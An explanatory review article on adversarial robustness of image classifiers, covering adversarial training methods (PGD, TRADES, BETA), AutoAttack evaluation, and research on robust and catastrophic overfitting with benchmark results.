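# Adversarial robustness of neural networks: training methods and guarantees from NeurIPS 2023 and ICLR 2024

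## What does it mean for a classifier to resist adversarial perturbations?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and can be very accurate on ordinary photographs. But in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for a person to see could make a network give the wrong label, and that other networks with a different design or different training data often mislabelled the same altered image. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right label despite such changes.

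Adversarial perturbations are a security concern because face recognition, malware detection and self-driving cars all use classifiers that somebody may want to fool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) also argue in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a network that can be fooled this way has not learned the underlying concepts robustly, even if nobody attacks it.

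### Why tiny changes are enough

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of this research, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, so each image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. If a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat" and 3.3 for "dog", with everything else lower, the margin is 0.8, and an attacker succeeds by pushing it below zero.

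Any image can become any other if the attacker may change it enough, so the question only makes sense with a limit on the change. The two usual limits are these:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around an image contains every image in which no value differs from the original by more than 8 of the 255 steps.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change: square every individual change, add them up, take the root. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 an attacker could move one value by half its range, or spread the budget evenly and move all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each.

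The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make. Researchers normally also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network completely. They choose the radii by convention, keeping them small enough that the true label should stay the same. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. This seems right, because a rotated or recoloured image can look unchanged to a person and still lie far outside the ball.

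*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why changing each input by at most 8 steps out of 255 can matter. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the margin by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96, which is more than the cat's margin of 0.8. In general the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the radius, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

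Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the margin mostly cancel. If each input value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the margin typically shifts by about 0.017, about 55 times less than under attack. A classifier can therefore be accurate on visibly noisy images and still fail on an adversarial change too small to see.

This account fully explains the fragility of linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the worst-case perturbation of radius 0.25 (on the 0-to-1 scale) raised it to 99%. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same account to hold, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks bend more along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear example shows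 that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain why trained networks are fragile.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Researchers also want to know the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Computing this second number is usually infeasible, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, and exact methods do not scale to large networks. Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds on it.

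One way to test robustness is to attack the classifier. Finding a perturbation that works proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but failing to find one proves nothing, since a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack, is therefore either equal to or higher than the true share of images on which the classifier is robust.

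A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label the classifier gives an image. If a method fails to produce a certificate, the image may still be safe, because the method's estimates may be too loose to prove it. Certified accuracy, the share of images with both a correct label and a certificate, therefore either equals the true robust accuracy or underestimates it.

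The accuracy a network keeps under attack is occasionally close to the accuracy that can be proved. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a network trained to be easy to certify on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the network still classified 93.96% of the test images correctly, and its designers had proved robustness for 93.32%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, which differ by only 64 of the 10,000 test images. For most networks the gap is much wider, especially if they were trained without certification in mind.

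### Training against an attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make a loss small on average over the training examples. The loss is not the count of errors, because that count moves in jumps and gives no slope to follow. It is a smooth stand-in, a surrogate loss, most often cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this procedure. Their objective, for an image x with label y, a loss L and an allowed set S of perturbations δ, is

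min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. It reads most easily from the inside out. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: with the network fixed, find the allowed perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimum is the defender's problem: choose weights for which even that worst loss is small on average. Adversarial training is the attempt to solve both, and in practice it alternates. For each batch of images, run an attack on the current network, then update the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary training data.

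It is not obvious that this alternation works. Under Danskin's theorem, a classical result, the slope of the loss at the worst perturbation is also a slope for the whole min-max problem. But the theorem requires a smoother function than a typical network computes and an exact solution of the inner problem, which nobody has. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

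The attack they used is projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step is

x′ ← Π [ x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) ]

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. For example, if a value is 100 in the original image and the radius is 8, the allowed range is 92 to 108. Suppose the attack starts at a randomly chosen 105 with a step of 2. If the gradient is positive at both steps, the first moves the value to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection returns to 108. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps of size 2.

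The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced earlier, takes just one step of the full radius from the original image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

On a linear model this is the best possible attack, and the example with 3,072 weights used it. On a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so several small steps work better than one big one. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Because robust accuracy varies by ten points with the attack, even for one network at one radius, a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is stated with it.

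PGD training is slow because every weight update needs several extra passes through the network to build the attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) report in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that it typically slows training by more than a factor of ten.

Their own contribution was a different loss, TRADES, which became the main alternative to Mądry's. It starts from a simple piece of bookkeeping. A classifier can fail on an attacked image because it was already wrong about the clean one, or because it was right but the image lay so close to the decision boundary that the attacker could push it across. The robust error is the sum of these two errors. TRADES gives each its own term:

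L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

with f(x) the network's output, x′ any allowed variant of x, and β a weight that the designer picks. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. In practice it is the KL divergence between the class probabilities for the clean and the perturbed image, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out; KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty never looks at the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images. One practical wrinkle is that the penalty is at its minimum, with zero slope, when x′ equals x. PGD would stay put there, so the attack has to begin from a slightly noisy copy.

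Raising the weight β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. Going from 1 to 5 added about six points of robust accuracy and lost about five of clean accuracy.

### Why the field needed a common test

For years each team tested its own defence with attacks it chose itself. The results were unreliable, because a weak attack makes a defence look strong and is easy to run by accident. Croce and Hein identified two reasons even PGD fails. First, its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the attack stuck on a plateau. Second, it uses the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero,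 and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions, so it can make a network look robust without making it more robust.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the radius and, at set checkpoints, halves them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far.
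- **Targeted APGD with the DLR loss** replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio: the margin, with its sign reversed, divided by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. A constant that multiplies every logit cancels out, so the rescaling problem disappears. The targeted version adjusts the formula a little and aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
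- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within the radius.
- **Square Attack** is a random search that reads only the network's output scores. It uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The variety matters more than the strength of any one member. For one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, the first attack alone left 79.67% of images standing, as if the network were almost invulnerable, and the full ensemble left 40.22%. (That network's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had not been fooled. Others were.)

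Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks, excluding randomised defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in 48 cases and differed by 0.03 points in the other. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Plain adversarial training lost comparatively little accuracy. Mądry's released CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES lost a little over 3 points, ending at 53.08%. Several newer defences that had been reported as stronger than Mądry's turned out to be weaker.

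RobustBench maintains a standing leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on submitted networks and also publish any lower robust accuracy found with an attack tailored to a particular defence. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients by construction, give varying outputs for the same input, or run an optimisation loop while classifying. Such defences often just make gradient attacks harder to carry out, and no standard test for them is reliable. These rules also exclude some legitimate approaches, particularly randomised ones. Even for eligible networks, AutoAttack can miss perturbations that would fool the classifier, so its results are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences.

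Four combinations of dataset and radius have become standard. CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The counts and scores below come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which covers 186 RobustBench models.

| Dataset | Threat model | Models listed | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model |
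|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable. ImageNet's score is higher than CIFAR-100's partly because its perturbation radius is half as large. All four top entries date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard in July 2026, so these are the best listed results but perhaps not the best that exist.

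### Where things stood in early 2023

By then adversarial training had been the standard defence for about five years, and progress on the main benchmark was slow. In March 2021 the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at ℓ∞ 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that aggregates benchmark results, lists 70.7% for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues, a gain of about four points in two years. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) wrote that the leaderboards had plateaued, and reported a widespread belief that robustness and accuracy might be irreconcilable. ImageNet had received much less attention and had more room for improvement. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) raised the best robust accuracy there from 44.4% to 50.2% for small networks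 and from 53.5% to 56.3% for large ones, mostly by changing the architecture and training recipe.

All of these are empirical defences. Their evidence is that known attacks fail, so a stronger attack can later lower their measured robustness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) still describes adversarial training as the most effective defence of this kind, but notes that it carries no formal guarantee.

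A certified defence comes with a proof that no future attack within the threat model can undo. The proof can come from passing a range of possible values through the network (interval bounds), limiting how fast its output can change (Lipschitz certificates), or taking a vote over many noisy copies of the image (randomised smoothing, whose guarantee holds with a stated confidence). Certified networks have been much less accurate. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, an early CIFAR-10 network by Wong and colleagues, trained for provable robustness at a radius of about 8/255, labelled only 27.07% of clean images correctly, against 87.30% for Mądry's. In 2020 Croce and Hein still judged that provable defences could not compete with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 for large perturbations.

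## Why does robustness collapse during training, and what prevents it?

A network can lose robustness as adversarial training continues. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with a one-step attack such as FGSM suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks.

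Robey and colleagues recorded both failures on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They saved each network at its best point, which they chose using held-out images, and again at the end of training. Against ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, accuracy fell from 46.74% to 39.90% for a network trained with PGD and from 42.64% to 1.49% for one trained with FGSM. At both points, the FGSM-trained network classified 94% of images correctly under FGSM, more than it did with no attack (82% and then 75%).

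### Robust overfitting as a game that loses its balance

Ordinary image classifiers rarely get worse with longer training, even though they are large enough to memorise their training data. An explanation of robust overfitting therefore has to involve something specific to adversarial training. Training usually starts with a high learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and the rate is cut sharply once or twice later. One clue to the cause is that robust test accuracy jumps just after the first cut and then starts to fall.

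In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) treat adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which perturbs the images. Robust accuracy settled at a constant level when they never cut the learning rate, but overfitting followed a cut at any point in training. They conclude that the cut makes the trainer too strong for the attacker.

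Their explanation depends on a distinction between robust and non-robust features, which they take from Ilyas and colleagues. A feature is any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the class. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average remains positive when an attacker makes y · f(x) as small as the radius allows, and non-robust otherwise. A faint texture that is common in dog photographs might be useful but non-robust, because an attacker can add it to a photograph of a cat.

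Suppose the attacker adds dog texture to a cat image in the training set. Before the learning rate is cut, the weight updates are too coarse for the network to fit every such image, so it gets many of them wrong. After the cut, smaller updates let it draw a more intricate boundary around individual training images, and it learns to label this one "cat". Training accuracy rises, but the network now wrongly associates dog texture with cats, which helps an attacker at test time. To turn a dog into a "cat", the attacker used to need features of some other class. Now it can add more dog texture, which is much easier to find when starting from a picture of a dog.

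Wang and colleagues tested several consequences of this explanation. They saved perturbed training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and showed them to the network again after epoch 150. The network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly without a learning-rate cut but most of them correctly with one, so it had memorised them after the cut. They also checked whether the errors reversed direction. If the explanation is right, a network that used to mistake training cats for dogs should start mistaking test dogs for cats. This reversed correlation grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. It is the most persuasive of their checks, since a general appeal to memorisation wouldn't predict the reversal.

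The strength of each player also affects overfitting. Larger cuts, up to a factor of 20, made overfitting steadily worse. Overfitting increased with the attack radius up to about 10/255 and then decreased, contrary to the prediction in earlier work that stronger attacks would make it worse throughout. This fits the idea of a contest, because a very weak attacker adds few misleading features for the network to memorise, and a very strong one is hard to overpower even after a cut.

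Wang and colleagues tried three ways to restore the balance between network and attacker after the learning-rate cut: a smaller cut, a stronger attacker, and a "bootstrapping" objective that limits how closely the network can fit individual images. All three reduced overfitting considerably. Their combined method, ReBAT, showed little or no robust overfitting even after 500 epochs, and they report good robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes). Early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last, is a simpler precaution. It avoids the decline but gives up whatever longer training might have added.

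Robey and colleagues instead blame the surrogate loss that the attacker maximises. BETA, their method with a different attack objective, lost only 0.3 points between its best and last checkpoints. This doesn't settle the matter, because BETA also uses a stronger attacker, which is one of the remedies proposed in the game account. It attacks every wrong class separately and keeps the most damaging result.

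### How a one-step attack stops working

One-step training is attractive because it needs only two forward and two backward passes through the network for each batch of images, whereas training with ten-step PGD needs eleven of each. But the single step has to be large, and a large step can overshoot even if it starts in the right direction.

Suppose the loss on an image is 1.0. As the attack moves along the signs of the gradient, the loss at first rises at a rate of 0.1 per 1/255, but this rate falls by 0.05 with every further 1/255. The loss therefore peaks at 1.1 after 2/255, returns to 1.0 at 4/255, and drops to 0.2 by 8/255. FGSM jumps straight to 8/255, which makes the image easier to classify. PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it can stay near the peak.

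Training on FGSM images favors this shape, because the network only has to perform well at the point where the jump lands. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, call the result epsilon overfitting, after the symbol ε for the radius. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at 8/255 and then attacked it with FGSM at other radii. The network classified 91.33% of images correctly at 5/255 but only 38.17% at 3/255. Accuracy could not be so much lower at the smaller radius if the loss rose steadily with distance.

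Adding random noise helps somewhat to prevent collapse. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed RS-FGSM, which starts FGSM from a random point within the perturbation radius. In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which doubles the noise and doesn't restrict the final perturbation to the radius. Both methods make the perturbed input less predictable. RS-FGSM still collapses at larger radii or on larger networks, while N-FGSM collapses less often.

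### Penalising abnormal adversarial examples

Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, looked at the individual training images on which the attack backfires. With η for the random starting noise and δ for the attack step, an image is an abnormal adversarial example if

L(x + η) > L(x + η + δ)

so that the step lowers the loss it was meant to raise. In an RS-FGSM run at radius 16/255, a few abnormal examples were present from early on. In the ninth epoch their number grew 19-fold, and robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 weight updates. Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle: a slightly distorted decision boundary produces abnormal examples, training on them distorts the boundary further, and the worse boundary produces more of them.

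Discarding the abnormal examples only delayed the collapse, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty, AAER, to the usual cross-entropy on attacked images:

λ₁ · (n/m) · [ λ₂ · D + λ₃ · max(V_abnormal − V_normal, 0) ]

Here n of the m images in the batch are abnormal, and D is the average amount by which the attack lowers their loss. V is the average squared Euclidean distance that the attack moves the logits, computed separately for abnormal and normal examples. The designer picks the three weights λ. The penalty is zero when a batch has no abnormal examples. It reuses outputs that training already computes, so it added only 0.2 seconds to an 11.0-second epoch on CIFAR-10. An epoch of ten-step PGD took 59.1 seconds.

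At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AAER made little difference. It raised N-FGSM's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.43% to 44.79%, while ten-step PGD training reached 46.95%. AAER helped more at larger radii, where the simpler methods collapse. At 16/255, it raised RS-FGSM's robust accuracy from zero to 17.03%. N-FGSM did not collapse at this radius, and AAER raised its robust accuracy from 19.06% to 20.18%.

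Lin and colleagues ran an ablation that removed parts of the penalty in turn, and the results complicate their explanation. Penalising the fall in loss, which defines an abnormal example, did not prevent collapse. Robust accuracy was zero whether this term was used alone or with the count n/m. Every version that avoided total collapse included the term that limits movement in the logits. The full penalty worked best, but the ablation suggests that it works largely by keeping the network's output smooth, and that abnormal examples mainly indicate where smoothing is needed.

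### Penalising curvature directly

If the underlying problem is a loss that bends too sharply, training can penalise the bending itself. Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points a and b within the radius and a third point c at a random position on the line between them. If c lies a fraction t of the way from a to b, the penalty is

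[ L(c) − (1 − t) · L(a) − t · L(b) ]²

which is zero when the loss is linear along that line. For example, if the loss is 1.0 at a and 1.4 at b, linearity predicts 1.2 halfway between them. If it is actually 1.5 there, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, which training multiplies by a weight λ and adds to the main loss.

GradAlign, an older penalty, compares gradients at two points and so has to differentiate through a gradient. Because of this, it took about three times as long as AAER in Lin and colleagues' timings. ELLE needs only the loss at three points, but Teymourian and colleagues found that it still took twice as long to train as their own one-step method and used three times the memory.

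When Teymourian and colleagues reran ELLE on CIFAR-10 with a penalty weight of λ = 1,000, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.63%, about three points below that of N-FGSM. Its clean accuracy was nearly five points higher (83.74% against 79.05%). Rocamora and colleagues recommend larger weights, from 4,000 to 20,000, but these lowered both accuracies in the CIFAR-10 reruns. On WideResNet-28-10, a much wider network, the larger weights often made the penalty overflow the computer's number format. Even with a weight of 1,000, robust accuracy on this network averaged 16.89% and varied greatly between runs.

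### Adjusting the step instead of the loss

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, leaves the loss alone and changes how far the attack moves. It estimates where the loss peaks from two gradients: g, which the attack computes at its starting point, and g′, which the weight update can supply at the attacked point for almost no extra work. With p for the signs of g, the ratio

r = (p · g′) / (sum of the absolute values of g)

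is the share of the initial slope that is left after the step. If the slope shrinks at a constant rate, it reaches zero at a distance of α / (1 − r), where α is the step just taken. In the example above, the slope halves after a move of 1/255, so r = 0.5 and the formula correctly puts the peak at 2/255.

In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at twice the radius. At radius 8/255, a ratio r of 0.9 gives the maximum of 16/255, and a ratio of 0.5 gives about 10/255. Each input value then moves by a random amount between zero and this limit. SORA avoids extra passes by using a running average of r from earlier batches, so it needs about as much computation as FGSM. This assumes that curvature changes slowly and affects all images alike.

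A related measure, the cosine similarity between g and g′, also works as a warning. In one FGSM run it began to drop at about batch 3,775, roughly 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated. The share of abnormal examples rose only after the two accuracies had separated. This order is consistent with Lin and colleagues' account, since they too hold that a distorted boundary produces the abnormal examples. The explanations of catastrophic overfitting are therefore mostly compatible. In the combined account, a fixed large step lets the network's loss become curved, the curvature makes the attack overshoot, and training on the overshot images increases the curvature, though researchers disagree about where to intervene.

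### Do one-step methods work without retuning?

A training method that saves compute loses that advantage if each new dataset requires a search for settings. AAER's published results rely on settings adjusted for each dataset. At radius 8/255, the N-FGSM version used λ₃ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on a dataset of house numbers and 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet. Teymourian and colleagues instead used one fixed configuration for SORA and ran the competing methods with their designers' recommended settings. They included two medical datasets that this field had not used before: PathMNIST, with images of colorectal tissue, and TissueMNIST, with images of kidney cells. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. The radius is 8/255, except on TissueMNIST, where it is 3/255.

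| Training method | Forward / backward passes per batch | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 / 2 | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.04% |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 43.95% | 1.90% | 48.15% |
| AAER (with N-FGSM) | 2 / 2 | 43.96% | 1.89% | 48.15% |
| ELLE | 3 / 2 | 40.63% | 34.60% | 42.67% |
| SORA | 2 / 2 | 43.83% | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| Two-step PGD | 3 / 3 | 42.30% | 40.84% | 46.75% |
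| Ten-step PGD | 11 / 11 | 46.15% | 50.70% | 48.56% |

N-FGSM and AAER perform as well as SORA on CIFAR-10 but collapse on PathMNIST with the same settings. Retuning doesn't fully fix this. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy against ten-step PGD on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, still below SORA's 43.56%, and lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly nine points. GradAlign stayed below 9% on PathMNIST at every setting that Teymourian and colleagues tried.

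But the comparison favours SORA, because two of its three settings were chosen on PathMNIST. The choice mattered, since raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut SORA's accuracy there against ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 19.90%. TissueMNIST is a fairer test because no method was tuned on it. N-FGSM and AAER scored about a percentage point higher than SORA there. Their scores were identical, which would happen if no abnormal examples appeared and AAER's penalty stayed at zero. SORA was also not tuned on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it led AAER in robust accuracy by 18.56% to 17.18% and in clean accuracy by nine points, though this was a single run. Overall, one configuration of SORA avoided collapse on every dataset tested, but it was not always the most robust one-step method.

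### Are the two failures related?

In both failures, a network does well on the perturbations it trains on and badly on others. However, the timing of the collapse in Lin and colleagues' RS-FGSM run counts against using Wang and colleagues' explanation of robust overfitting for both. The collapse came in epoch 9, and the learning rate was due to rise until epoch 15, so a cut in the learning rate cannot have triggered it.

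Remedies for one kind of overfitting don't prevent the other. Lin and colleagues added a one-step version of the TRADES penalty to RS-FGSM, and robust accuracy at radius 12/255 still fell below 1%. They report that methods designed for robust overfitting also fail to stop catastrophic overfitting. They then trained N-FGSM with AAER for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. AAER prevented catastrophic overfitting, but robust accuracy ended at 37.38%, compared with 48.31% after a 30-epoch schedule, which looks like robust overfitting.

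Lin, Yu, Han and Liu nevertheless proposed that the different kinds of overfitting share a common element in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024). They observed that in each kind, the network suddenly becomes highly confident about certain training images and remains so. Their remedy is to remove those images or alter them with data augmentation. The triggers could still differ, since a learning-rate cut and an overshooting attack could both lead to the same kind of memorisation.

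Multi-step training is still safer when there is enough compute for it, as Teymourian and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests on PathMNIST, ten-step PGD was 15 points more robust than SORA. Using two steps closed about a third of that gap with modest extra computation, but two-step training can still collapse. On the house-number dataset at radius 12/255, Lin and colleagues found that two-step PGD training gave a robust accuracy of 0.02%, compared with 37.65% for ten steps.

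## Does adversarial training minimise the right loss?

Adversarial training is meant to reduce the number of images on which an attacker can cause an error. But the attacker and the defender both optimise a surrogate for that number, usually cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution is sound for the defender, who minimises the loss, but not for the attacker, who maximises it. They also blame the substitution for robust overfitting.

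### Why cross-entropy can mislead an attacker

A network that misclassifies an image gives the true class a probability of at most 0.5, so the cross-entropy on that image is at least −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the average cross-entropy on attacked images falls to 0.069, the network can be wrong on at most 10% of them. Lowering the average loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the error rate, which the defender wants to reduce.

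The attacker needs a guarantee that a high loss means an error, and cross-entropy doesn't provide one. In an example from Robey and colleagues, worked here with ten classes, the attacker can choose between two altered versions of an image. For the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the prediction is correct but the cross-entropy is 2.21. For the second, the network gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first version and misses the error, even with a perfect optimiser.

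With ten classes, a prediction is certainly right if the true class gets a probability above 1/2 and certainly wrong if it gets less than 1/10. Cross-entropy is therefore ambiguous about whether the prediction is right only between 0.69 and 2.30, and an attacker who pushes it above 2.30 has always found an error. The upper limit rises to 6.91 with 1,000 classes. With two classes, there is no ambiguous range because cross-entropy rises whenever the margin falls.

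The same failure can occur in a very simple linear classifier. Robey and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and has logits of 1, 0 and 0. Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. At (0.57, −0.43), the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts the third class, although cross-entropy is slightly lower (0.92 against 0.97). This happens because cross-entropy depends on the logits of all the wrong classes together, while an error requires only one of them to exceed the correct class's logit.

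### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

The remedy is to give the attacker an objective that tracks errors exactly. For each wrong class j, Robey and colleagues define the negative margin

M_j(x + δ) = f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

where f_j is the logit of class j and f_y that of the true class. An error occurs when at least one of these values is positive. The attacker therefore looks for the perturbation δ and the wrong class j that together make M_j as large as possible. If the maximum is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example. If it is negative, none exists within the radius. The negative margin also has a usable gradient, so the attacker can follow a slope without giving up the link to errors.

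The defender keeps cross-entropy, now measured at the point that the attacker found:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ], where δ* maximises the largest M_j(x + δ)

Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises. This version is non-zero-sum because the attacker and defender have different objectives.

Robey and colleagues turn the attacker's half into an algorithm called BETA, for Best Targeted Attack:

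1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
2. For each class j, take a gradient step that raises M_j, using any standard optimiser.
3. Return each perturbation to the allowed radius and the valid range of pixel values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then keep the perturbation with the largest negative margin.

During training, after the attacker perturbs an image, the defender updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy on it. The guarantee about finding errors assumes that the attacker reaches the true maximum of its objective, which gradient steps on a deep network can't ensure.

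BETA's main drawback is the compute it needs, since it runs one attack per wrong class, or nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Attacking only the highest-scoring wrong class would be faster, but it can fail. Mianjy and Arora show this in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* with another linear classifier, whose logits are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂. The input (1, 0) scores 2, 1 and 0, so the faster method would attack the second class, which can never overtake the first within a radius of 0.3. It would miss the third class, whose score rises to 3 at (1, 0.3), above the first class's 2.

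### How well BETA trains and tests networks

Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. MART is another variant of adversarial training, and APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. Each cell gives accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the last.

| Training method | Clean | Ten-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% / 83.21% | 46.74% / 39.90% | 44.36% / 42.62% |
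| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% / 81.42% | 47.85% / 42.31% | 43.34% / 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% / 77.20% | 49.08% / 41.12% | 45.00% / 42.90% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% / 86.67% | 44.02% / 43.22% | 41.44% / 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% / 85.30% | 45.67% / 45.39% | 44.32% / 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% / 81.72% | 49.96% / 48.67% | 45.27% / 45.25% |
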